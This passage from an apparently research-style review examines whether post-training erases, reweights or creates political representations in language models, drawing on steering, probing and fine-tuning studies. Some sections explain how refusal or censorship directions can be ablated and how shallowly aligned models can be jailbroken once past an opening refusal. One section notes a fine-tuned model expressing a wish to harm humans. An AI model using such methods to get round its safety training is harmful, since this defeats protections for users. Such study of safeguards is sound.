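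The abortion example is less convincing. Under the progressive push, the base model wrote that abortion is a right only for those who can afford it and criticised the Hyde Amendment, which bars most federal funding for abortion. But it had already called abortion access a right in its unsteered completion, so the push may have added detail without changing the stance. The chat model again called the issue complex. On the steak prompt, both models gave cooking advice regardless of the push.

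This experiment is the best argument for the changed-expression view. The same fixed steering vector changes the base model's text but leaves the chat model's text balanced. A weaker readout predicts this result, while a narrower spread of scores alone would not produce it. Taking the vector from the wrong model can't alone explain the result either, because Tam's SAE learned these features from the chat model's own activations.

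However, Tam measured the scores numerically but showed the effect on the text through examples, so it is hard to tell how often the pattern held or how large the exceptions were. Single features are also only a small part of the partisan axis. At the same strength, a push along the whole direction shifted the score by 12, about eight times as much as the anti-Biden feature. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushes along that whole direction did change the chat model's text, so post-training can't have removed every way the axis affects the output.

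### Functional and structural neutrality

Tam calls the chat model's neutrality functional rather than structural, meaning that the model still has a partisan direction but does not use it under normal conditions. A structurally neutral model would have no such direction to activate. If Tam is right, correcting political bias would mean changing the model's tendency to use what it has learned about partisanship, which is a different task from deleting that knowledge.

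She expects functional neutrality to be fragile. Over a long conversation, a model may infer a user's party and accumulate a partisan signal in its activations. Since the rightward and leftward feature contributions almost cancel, she argues, a small change in which features are active could make one side outweigh the other. However, she bases this prediction about conversations on single unfinished sentences. The near-cancellation may also be due to chance rather than a balancing mechanism. If 64 contributions of the observed average size had random signs, their sum would typically be around 0.05 in either direction, which is about what she found.

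Tam cautions that she studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and that other developers use different annotators, reward models and objectives. xAI's Grok, for example, seems to have a deliberately distinctive editorial voice, so its training may have left a different internal pattern. Tam also notes that the probe comes from the chat version alone, which weakens the comparison of spreads more than it weakens the steering result.

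The chat model's answers suggest that "severing", her word for what happened to the causal pathway, is too strong as a general description. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, the same model gave neutral responses in only about one case in nine. With neutral and unsure responses removed, its agreement score was slightly higher than the base model's (73.9% against 70.1%). The benchmark did not examine activations, but a model that takes a position this often must have some way of turning political information into text. If post-training weakened that connection, it did so much more for some kinds of prompt than for others.

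### What happened to the toxicity analogy

Tam compares her result with work on toxic language and on safety, and suggests that current alignment methods may generally disconnect representations without deleting them. None of that earlier work is about politics, and researchers have since revised part of it.

The toxicity finding comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They worked with GPT-2 medium, a small and much older base model, and looked at its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that contain individual neurons. An MLP block adds

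Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

to the residual stream x. Neuron i always writes along the same vector vᵢ, and its activation mᵢ depends on how x lines up with another fixed vector, kᵢ (σ is a simple nonlinear function).

Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe with 94% accuracy and identified the 128 neurons whose vectors were most closely aligned with it. They then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and average toxicity on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Training barely changed the weights, with every parameter keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons could still write the same vectors, but they were less active because many small changes across the layers had shifted their inputs away from the regions that trigger them. When the researchers reactivated the neurons, the model produced toxic text again.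 They concluded that DPO bypasses the capability rather than removing it.

Later that year, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the effect those neurons explain. They used activation patching, which copies selected activations from one model into another, to give only the toxic neurons in the pre-DPO model their post-DPO values. Across four models, this reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reduced toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, but patching the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reduced it only to 0.488, about 3% of the full drop.

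The rest came from small shifts spread over all the MLP neurons. Roughly half of the neurons moved the activation away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards that direction, for a net shift away. Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that moved it away, including many that write against toxicity and had become more active. Toxicity in Llama fell to 0.278, which is about 85% of the reduction seen in the DPO model.

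The corrected account still supports the claim that preference training leaves most of the model's mechanisms in place, since the weights again barely changed. It fits less well with the idea that training cuts a pathway, because DPO lowered the activation's score along the toxicity direction, which a change in readout alone would not do. On this evidence, toxicity is at least as good an analogy for reweighting as for a change in readout.

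If training leaves a representation in place, erasing that representation should make the change in output more durable. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes current alignment techniques as "output suppressors" and proposes a method that erases toxic representations token by token. On GPT-2 small, the method reduced toxicity on unfamiliar prompts from 0.512 to 0.191 with almost no loss in ordinary text prediction. The erased models also withstood retraining and adaptive jailbreaks (attempts to get round the safety training) better than models trained only to change their outputs. This result is consistent with the bypass account, though nobody has yet shown a similar one for partisanship.

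### Changes in the first few tokens

The safety analogy concerns where in a response the change occurs. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) defines shallow safety alignment as training that alters the base model's predictions mainly over the first few output tokens, enough to start a refusal. To measure it, researchers compare the two models' predictions at each position k of a response y to a prompt x:

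D(k) = average of KL( π_chat(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models is zero when they assign the same probabilities to every possible next token, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. In safety-trained models, the divergence was mostly at the start of a response. Making a model without safety training begin with a refusal made it nearly as safe as a trained one, and a trained model that got past the opening without refusing was easily led into harmful answers.

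Two papers offer related explanations. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every prediction that follows, while a late token contributes only to its own. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) bases its explanation on the base model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. Once a response opens with a refusal, the base model already tends to continue it, so SFT and DPO have little left to correct at later positions. The paper proves, under an assumption about the base model's predictions, that the training signal is initially concentrated near the start of the response.

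A similar process could explain political neutrality. If the chat model has mainly learned to open with a phrase such as "a complex and sensitive issue", the base model should write a balanced continuation when given the same opening. Testing this would take little compute, and a positive result would fit Tam's description of a mask. But it would not show which internal change produced the opening, because a new direction, a smaller score or a weaker readout could each alter the first few tokens. The divergence measures output probabilities, so "shallow" here refers to how early the change appears in the text rather than to which layers of the network changed.

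Post-training can also have effects that last beyond the start of an answer. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models on safety with automatically checkable rewards, produced a large divergence on safety prompts that lasted through the reasoning and the final answer, and a small one on general prompts. A chat model that learned political balance this way might differ from its base model throughout an answer.

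Whether post-training preserves internal geometry also depends on the algorithm. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference methods to three small models and used probes to measure how well activations separated preferred from rejected responses. PPO barely changed the separation, and KTO, a method that learns from individual good and bad responses, improved it. DPO made it worse in the Llama and Qwen models, partly by rotating features that were present both before and after training. All three models were already chat models before this training, and the probes concerned general preferences, so the study offers little evidence about the step from base to chat. But it is evidence against treating preserved geometry as a general property of alignment, especially since Meta used DPO.

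### Evidence from political censorship

Research on censorship in Chinese models also concerns politics, though not the left-right divide. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied how nine open models from five developers handle subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang. He distinguishes between detection, which is whether activations show that a subject is sensitive, and routing, which is the learned process that then determines whether the model answers, refuses or reframes the question.

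Frank also shows that a probe's high accuracy can be weak evidence. His probes separated sensitive prompts from matched controls perfectly, but they did equally well at separating food from technology, and even on randomly shuffled labels, because he had only 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions. Only tests on subjects left out of the training set were informative, and the probes still reached 94–100% on those. Tam's probe is much less vulnerable to this problem, because she had far more tweets than dimensions and cross-validated the result.

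Frank removed the political-sensitivity direction from the activations of four models. Three then gave mostly accurate factual answers, so they had kept the information, and post-training had apparently controlled how they expressed it. The fourth often substituted wrong historical events, which he attributes to factual knowledge being entangled with the censorship direction.

Frank's results broadly support the changed-expression view, but the mechanism differs from the one Tam proposes. In Frank's models, removing the sensitivity direction changes the text, so later layers must be using it, and it acts as a trigger for a learned policy. Tam claims that the partisan direction no longer influences the text. A chat model could well have both, with one direction that marks a subject as contested and triggers a careful answer, and another that carries partisan content the answer leaves out.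 Frank did not compare each chat model with its own base version, so his results cannot directly show that the routing arose in post-training.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. Their activations also matched on every other group of prompts except those about politically sensitive Chinese subjects, where they remained far apart. The same procedure found no such gap in a Llama 2 pair.

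The paper claims that the difference probably arose during post-training, but not that Qwen's developers intended it. The result still counts against a strict version of the changed-expression view. If post-training had altered only the last step from activation to text, the activations on Chinese political subjects should have matched as well as those on other subjects. Post-training seems to have changed the representation itself, at least for these subjects in Qwen.

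## The view that post-training reweights what pretraining learned

Qwen's activations on Chinese political subjects suggest that post-training can alter a political representation as well as its effect on the text. The alteration could still be modest. On the reweighting view, post-training only rescales or shifts scores along directions learned in pretraining. If sᴮ is a text's political score in the base model and sᶜ is its score in the chat model, then

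sᶜ ≈ a + g·sᴮ

where g is the gain and a is the offset. In the toy example, the squeezed scores had g = 0.1 and a = 0.

There is a fair amount of evidence that political and similar directions come from pretraining, but much less that post-training changes g or a.

### Political content in the training data

If models learn political positions in pretraining, those positions should appear in the pretraining text, and base models should reflect them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues tested both predictions on Pythia 12B, Falcon 2 11B and OLMo 3 7B in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose models whose pretraining data do not overlap, so a pattern common to all three could not come from a shared dataset. Of the three, only OLMo 3 has public post-training data and public checkpoints between the training stages.

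The researchers drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, and processed the DPO data in full. They excluded code, mathematics and text in other languages, then had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label also covered documents with no political content.

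| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

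All six datasets lean left. The post-training data contain less political content than the pretraining data, but the political content they do have is more one-sided. Some of it may have little to do with parties or policies. One of the most frequent topics among the politically labelled SFT documents has "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful" among its top words, which suggests model answers to offensive requests.

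The classifier may understate the left's lead, because on news articles rated by human experts it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Its false positives are harder to judge, because about 95% of the pretraining documents are neutral and the test sets contained far fewer neutral documents or none. A second count, by news outlet, also put the left ahead, but it included only documents that the classifier had already labelled as political, and 74 of its 94 outlets were classed as left-leaning.

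To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, the stance of a dataset is

S = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, online questionnaires that match voters with parties. They combined six wordings of each statement with 12 prompts and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement.

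Across the eight issues, the stances of base OLMo 3 correlated with those in its main pretraining corpus at r = 0.92. The same correlation was 0.88 for Falcon and 0.66 for Pythia, whose confidence interval included zero, partly because it gave many invalid answers. OLMo 3's stances correlated with those in the SFT data at 0.96 after SFT, and with those in the DPO data at 0.93 after DPO. They pointed the same way at every checkpoint and differed only in size.

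The reweighting view predicts these correlations, but they are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Each is calculated from only eight data points, and the interval for base OLMo 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99. The four pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. Base OLMo 3's stances would probably correlate almost as well with Falcon's corpus, so we can't use the result to trace them to particular training text. Ceron and colleagues claim only an association, not a causal link.

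A correlation also can't detect a change in gain or offset. If post-training doubled every stance, or moved all of them by the same amount, r would stay the same. The sizes of the stances are more informative. The paper's appendix gives document counts, apparently from the OLMo 2 versions of the datasets, from which these stances follow:

| Policy | Pretraining | SFT data | DPO data |
|---|---|---|---|
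| Expanded welfare state | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.36 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.55 |

On welfare and migration, the stances in the post-training data go in the same direction as those in the pretraining data, but are stronger. On free markets, the stances differ little. In the OLMo 3 data, the SFT stances were significantly stronger than the pretraining stances on five of the eight issues, and the DPO stances were significantly stronger on three. Training on such data could plausibly strengthen a model's stances on some issues without reversing any.

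Attempts to link post-training data directly to a model's leanings have been less successful. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared an earlier OLMo model's positions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the stances in its post-training data and found no significant correlation. But the SFT data covered only 15 of the cases and the preference data only 10, so the test could easily have missed a real link.

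### How a base model can lean left and score near the centre

Most base models score near the centre on voter surveys, which is compatible with the finding that a base model already has left-leaning stances. That finding rests on a correlation across issues, which depends on the pattern of the model's stances, while a position on a single left–right axis depends on their size.

Suppose the training data lean left by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on four issues. A base model that expresses a tenth of each lean has stances of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. A chat model that expresses half has stances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both sets of stances correlate perfectly with the data, but the base model's average lean is 0.05 and the chat model's is 0.25. The chat model's stances equal the base model's multiplied by a gain of 5, with no offset.

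Detecting a small lean also requires many answers. A model that supports a policy 55% of the time has a stance of 0.10. With 2,160 independent answers, the standard error is about 0.02, small enough to detect that lean. Aldahoul and colleagues collected ten answers for each survey question, which raises the standard error to about 0.32 and makes a lean of 0.10 indistinguishable from chance. Even with the larger sample, base OLMo 3 had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues.

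The results on presidential candidates also fit this account. Potter and colleagues found that base models already favoured Biden and that chat models favoured him more. But the stronger preference in chat models' answers may not mean that post-training amplified a political direction, since chat models also respond more to the content of questions in general. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the models' activations.

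### Truthfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1

The closest evidence from models' internal representations concerns truthfulness and refusal. Du and colleagues compared directions for both in several model families, including the Llama 3.1 8B pair that Tam studied. They also tested a third version of Llama, whose only post-training was SFT on the open Tülu 3 data. That version shares Meta's base model but is not a stage in the training of Meta's chat model.

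For truthfulness, they used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

t = mean h(true) − mean h(false)

In Llama, the activations came from layer 12, at the last token of the statement. The directions from the base, SFT and chat versions had high cosine similarity, meaning they pointed nearly the same way.

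The researchers then used t as a probe, fitting it on five sets of statements and testing it on a sixth. They also steered the model by adding or subtracting t, which should make it call a false statement true or a true one false. They measured the steering effect as a share of the largest possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), so 1 means a complete reversal. The table gives results for the chat model, using its own direction and the base model's.

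| Statements about | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
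| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction worked about as well as the chat model's own. It also steered the chat model about as strongly as it steered the base model, where the effects ranged from 0.61 to 0.83. For truthfulness, post-training therefore preserved both the direction and its influence on the answer. Du and colleagues did not report whether the scores of ordinary statements spread out, narrowed or shifted, so their result supports the idea that directions survive post-training but gives no example of a change in gain or offset.

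Their work on factual knowledge does not entirely fit this view. They copied activations from a true statement into the processing of a false one, to see whether the model would then answer "TRUE". Activations from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, while activations from the chat model often failed in the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones, which reweighting alone would not do.

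Refusal gave a very different result. Du and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, again by subtracting averages. They tested it by removing the direction while the model answered harmful requests, which should reduce refusals, and by adding it for harmless requests, which should produce them. These are the refusal rates for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B:

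| Direction used | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model, and its cosine similarity with the chat model's direction was very low. Adding the base direction to the SFT version, however, made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than the 59% in the base model. Removing the direction left the SFT version's refusals of harmful requests unchanged at 99%.

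Other model families gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base direction reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, it reduced them from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by removing the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues count both as failed transfers, but the Qwen result looks more like a partial success.

The low similarity between Llama's base and chat directions may also exaggerate how much post-training changed the model. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the direction found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests may reflect harmful content more than refusal. The researchers also used different prompt formats, taking the chat direction from the last token of the official chat format and the base direction from an earlier token in a plain question-and-answer format. They cite earlier work in which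 a chat model's refusal direction affected its base model. This suggests that the base model already had some connection between that direction and refusals, even though a direction fitted on the base model missed it.

### Which of the two a political stance resembles

Du and colleagues did not test politics, so their results apply to it only by analogy. Partisanship resembles truthfulness in that both are properties of a text, and a base model that recognises a Republican speech can predict its next words better. A direction that separates left-wing from right-wing text is therefore likely to form in pretraining and, if it behaves like truthfulness, to survive post-training.

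Declining to take a side is more like refusal, since the assistant does it in its answer, where post-training can reward it directly. Post-training could create or heavily alter a direction that triggers a balanced response even if it left the partisan direction unchanged.

The leftward shift in forced-choice answers does not fit either analogy neatly, because it concerns which side the assistant takes. A 2024 result on multiple-choice questions may be relevant, since political surveys often use that format. According to Du and colleagues' summary, Panickssery and colleagues found that steering vectors for answering such questions were similar in the base and chat versions of Llama 2. However, the two versions could choose between options in a similar way without sharing a political direction.

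*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotion equally well in base and chat models, even though post-training had rearranged the geometry of the representations. Political probes trained on a base model and its chat version could likewise both score an AUC of 0.94 and still point in different directions, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that the direction stayed the same.

### Character traits before and after post-training

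Research on personas, the characters a model can write as, comes closer to the idea of a stance. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four non-political traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo 3 7B, the model whose political data Ceron and colleagues analysed.

At each of 17 checkpoints, they prompted the model to write as a character with the trait and as one without it. Another language model discarded text that was incoherent or did not show the intended trait. The persona vector was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of remaining texts. When steering, they scaled each push to the typical length of an activation in the steered model, so that pushes were comparable between models whose activations differ in size.

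Vectors that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still steered the finished chat model. The earliest vectors worked even though their cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Because a vector that only partly overlaps with the model's own can still steer it, successful steering is weak evidence that two directions are identical.

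The persona vectors had less effect after post-training. Most of the drop came at the DPO stage, and the later reinforcement learning stage reduced the effect only slightly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume".

The experiment fits the changed-expression view at least as well as the reweighting view, even though that phrase sounds like reweighting. In the toy example, a smaller readout weight weakened the response to a fixed push, while a lower gain left the response unchanged. To show a lower gain, the researchers would need to measure how far unsteered answers lie along the persona vector before and after DPO.

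The results on a second model, Apertus 8B, were similar, but post-training reduced the effect of most trait vectors less than in OLMo 3. For the evil trait, however, vectors from before the 13-trillion-token point in pretraining hardly affected the chat model. Transfer from base to chat evidently depends on the trait and the model.

### The assistant as a character from pretraining

These results fit the broader account of post-training in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The paper proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A training response is evidence about what sort of character would give it, and the model adjusts the Assistant's other traits to match.

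Reweighting can produce changes that seem unrelated to the training data. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that was trained to write insecure code and then also generated text expressing a wish to harm humans. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, generated the claim that the United States has 38 states, as if the text had been written in the nineteenth century. They also note that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its chat version, which suggests that the two models share most of their features.

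This account would explain how post-training data with little political content could still change a model's political answers. If careful, polite explanations in the pretraining text came mostly from left-leaning writers, rewarding that style could move the Assistant to the left without any examples about taxes or abortion. This is speculation, and the style could instead be associated with the right. In the congressional tweets that Tam studied, the feature for formal, source-citing text pointed towards the Republicans.

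*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the link between the Assistant and other characters experimentally. It fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about humans, which contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, but the Assistant still took on the characters' traits. A political version could use stories whose characters hold known views and then test the Assistant on policy questions.

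*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes another version of this account, the hypothesis that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers and that its values come from whatever those fragments contain. A single selected character should have political views that go together as they do in real people, while a mixture could combine positions that few voters hold together. Measuring stances issue by issue could help distinguish the two, but placing the model on a single left–right axis would not.

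Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and it is compatible with more than one internal mechanism. Making a particular character more likely could involve a new offset along a political direction, or later layers could rely on different directions when the Assistant is speaking.

### Measuring a change in gain or offset

To support the reweighting view directly, researchers would need to fit a political direction separately in the base and chat models, using the same labelled texts and prompt format. If the two directions were closely aligned, they could score new texts along a common axis in both models and estimate g and a from the paired scores. They would have to fix the direction's length, because the length of a probe's weight vector is arbitrary, and allow for any overall change in activation size.

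Tam fitted her probe only in the chat model, so her figures cannot be used to make such an estimate. A control direction for something apolitical, such as formality, would help interpret a new estimate. If scores along that direction narrowed as much as the political scores, post-training would have made the model's activations more uniform in general, and the narrowing of the political scores would need no separate explanation.

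## The view that post-training creates new political structure

Post-training can change the gain or offset of a political direction only if the base model already has that direction. The stronger view is that post-training adds new political directions. Two lines of research could support this view. In training experiments, fairly small datasets quickly set the stances a model expresses. In model diffing, researchers find directions in chat models that seem to have no counterpart in the base model.

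The training experiments are partly about politics, but they measure answers, and a model could give new answers using directions it already had. Diffing examines activations, but nobody seems to have used it to look for left–right latents in a base model and its own chat version.

### How quickly supervised fine-tuning sets a stance

Comparing finished models can't show when a stance appeared. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead post-trained four base models and saved copies, or checkpoints, during training. They used models with 3 and 8 billion weights from the Llama 3 family and models with 4 and 8 billion from Qwen 3. They tested the checkpoints on 550 questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 subjects such as immigration and abortion.

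Each checkpoint generated five responses to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that a response supported the subject, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these probabilities gave a stance profile for each subject T:

v(T) = average of [ P(support), P(neutral), P(oppose) ]

Drift is the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints. Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before the stance comes close to its highest or lowest value. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 92% of them.

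Bhatia and colleagues compared two SFT datasets, neither of which was meant to teach political positions. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, which are mostly neutral in tone on contested subjects. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and responses for everyday tasks. Training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

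The datasets' content matches these results. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Pretraining alone doesn't determine a chat model's stances, since the same base model can acquire different ones.

Some of the early jump may have little to do with politics. GPT-4o had to label each response with one of three stances and had no label for unrelated or incoherent text, which base models often produce. A model that was only learning to answer the question would therefore also have shown a drift. This can't explain why two datasets gave the same model different profiles, but it makes the size of the early jump hard to interpret.

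### Preference data with little difference in stance

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen reference copy. They used two popular preference datasets. The changes in stance after training on one of them, UltraFeedback, were:

| Subject | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
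| Abortion | Support | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate change | Support | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

They describe these drifts as minimal. That is fair for most of them, but SimPO's 0.27 on climate change is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. Every change in neutrality is negative, so ordinary preference training made the models slightly more opinionated. If Llama 3.1 behaved the same way, its neutral voice would more likely have come from SFT than from DPO. But Meta built much of its SFT data from responses that a reward model had selected, so human preferences could have shaped the model at that stage too.

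Bhatia and colleagues argue that preference training has little effect on stance because the chosen and rejected responses in the preference datasets differ mainly in length, tone and style. To test this, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supporting response as preferred in one condition and reversed the labels in the other.

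With this clearer signal, the training method mattered much more. On immigration, PPO still left Llama 3 3B's support almost unchanged in both conditions, because its objective penalises departures from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. When training favoured the supporting response, SimPO raised support by 0.15 and DPO by 0.53. When training favoured the opposing response, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but not far enough to make it the main stance.

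Bhatia and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the DPO loss, which gives the strongest training signal when the starting model already assigns the preferred response a high probability. A method that mainly strengthens existing tendencies fits the reweighting view better than the new-structure view.

### Training on Democratic and Republican answers

Support for immigration and support for gun rights are associated with different parties, so changes in support across issues can't simply be added up to measure partisan lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models directly on partisan answers. From Pew Research Center surveys, they selected 200 questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each to make 2,500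 training examples and kept the other half for testing. On many questions the two parties' answers had similar distributions, so the partisan labels sometimes overstate the disagreement.

The researchers made 11 versions of the training data, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order.

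GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. In this experiment, a model generated eight answers, and each earned a reward r according to whether it matched a target. For every prompt, the target was the Democratic answer with probability p, the Democratic share in that version of the data, and otherwise the Republican answer. In its standard form, GRPO gives answer i the training signal

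Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / sd(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes answers with a positive A likelier and those with a negative A less likely. If six of the eight answers match the target, the six become likelier and the other two less so. If all eight are the same, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO therefore has little effect on a model that already answers confidently.

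Liu and colleagues measured partisanship by the share of Democratic answers among those that matched either party:

agreement = n_D / (n_D + n_R)

On questions covered in training, all the models leaned further from an even split than their data did. Llama 3.1 8B leaned 12 percentage points further on average. The researchers recorded only the most likely option, which can make a modest preference look absolute, but the amplification remained when they scored the full probabilities. It was weakest in the sequences that ended with GRPO, and it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The amplification also appeared when the experiment started from chat models, including the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

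How easily a preference could be undone depended on the training method. The researchers took 11 SFT versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further on every mixture. A second round of SFT brought all of them back to an even split when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic. After DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to their original preference, and reversing an extreme preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. Some models trained in sequences that included GRPO never returned to an even split, whatever the mixture.

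Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the methods themselves, but their learning rate was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. Although lower rates are normal for DPO and GRPO, the smaller updates they produce may account for part of the persistence.

Two further tests measured how stable the preferences were. In the steering test, the researchers added a vector based on the difference in activations between the two parties' answers. In the task-vector test, they scaled down the change in weights from the final training stage. The flip rate is the share of answers matching the model's preferred party that switched to the other party's answer. These are the rates for Llama models with two training stages, on covered questions:

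| Preference after first stage | Preference after final stage | Steering | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Republican | Republican | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Republican | Democratic | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Democratic | Republican | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Steering flipped far more answers in models that had been neutral throughout than in models with a constant partisan preference. This could happen without any new structure, because a neutral model is close to the point where its answer would switch and needs only a small push, while a partisan model's large offset puts it further away. The task-vector result shows that the first preference was still recoverable after later training had reversed it. The method partly guarantees this result, since shrinking the last update moves the weights back towards the earlier checkpoint.

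### What the unseen questions suggest

Post-training also changed the models' answers to the 100 questions they had not seen. The post-training data does not show which answers to those questions are Democratic, so if post-training had created the partisan axis, the models would have had no basis for placing the new questions on it. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned in pretraining which positions go together, and post-training pushed them towards one side.

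A comparison with the study's other experiments supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with answers typical of more and less educated respondents, and with answers typical of evangelical Protestants and everyone else. The table's lean is the average distance, in percentage points, between Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score and an even split, across all mixtures and training sequences. A model that reproduced its data exactly would have a lean of 27.

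| Groups compared | Training examples | Lean, covered questions | Lean, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 2,500 | 35.5 | 18.8 |
| Education | 1,950 | 37.3 | 9.2 |
| Religion | 1,300 | 36.1 | 19.7 |

The leans for party and education are almost equal on questions covered in training, but on unseen questions the party lean is twice as large. Qwen and OLMo show the same pattern. The amount of training data can't explain it, because religion had the fewest examples and carried over about as well as party. A plausible reason is that the positions of American partisans and of evangelicals form more recognisable groups in ordinary text than those of graduates do. A base model would then already have a partisan dimension that training could shift it along, but only a weak educational one.

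Some unseen questions may also have closely resembled questions in the training set. A model that learned a Republican answer about one gun law could apply it to another without a general representation of party. Roughly half of the lean on questions in the training set did not carry over to unseen ones. The model may have newly learned that part, but as answers to particular questions rather than as a political axis.

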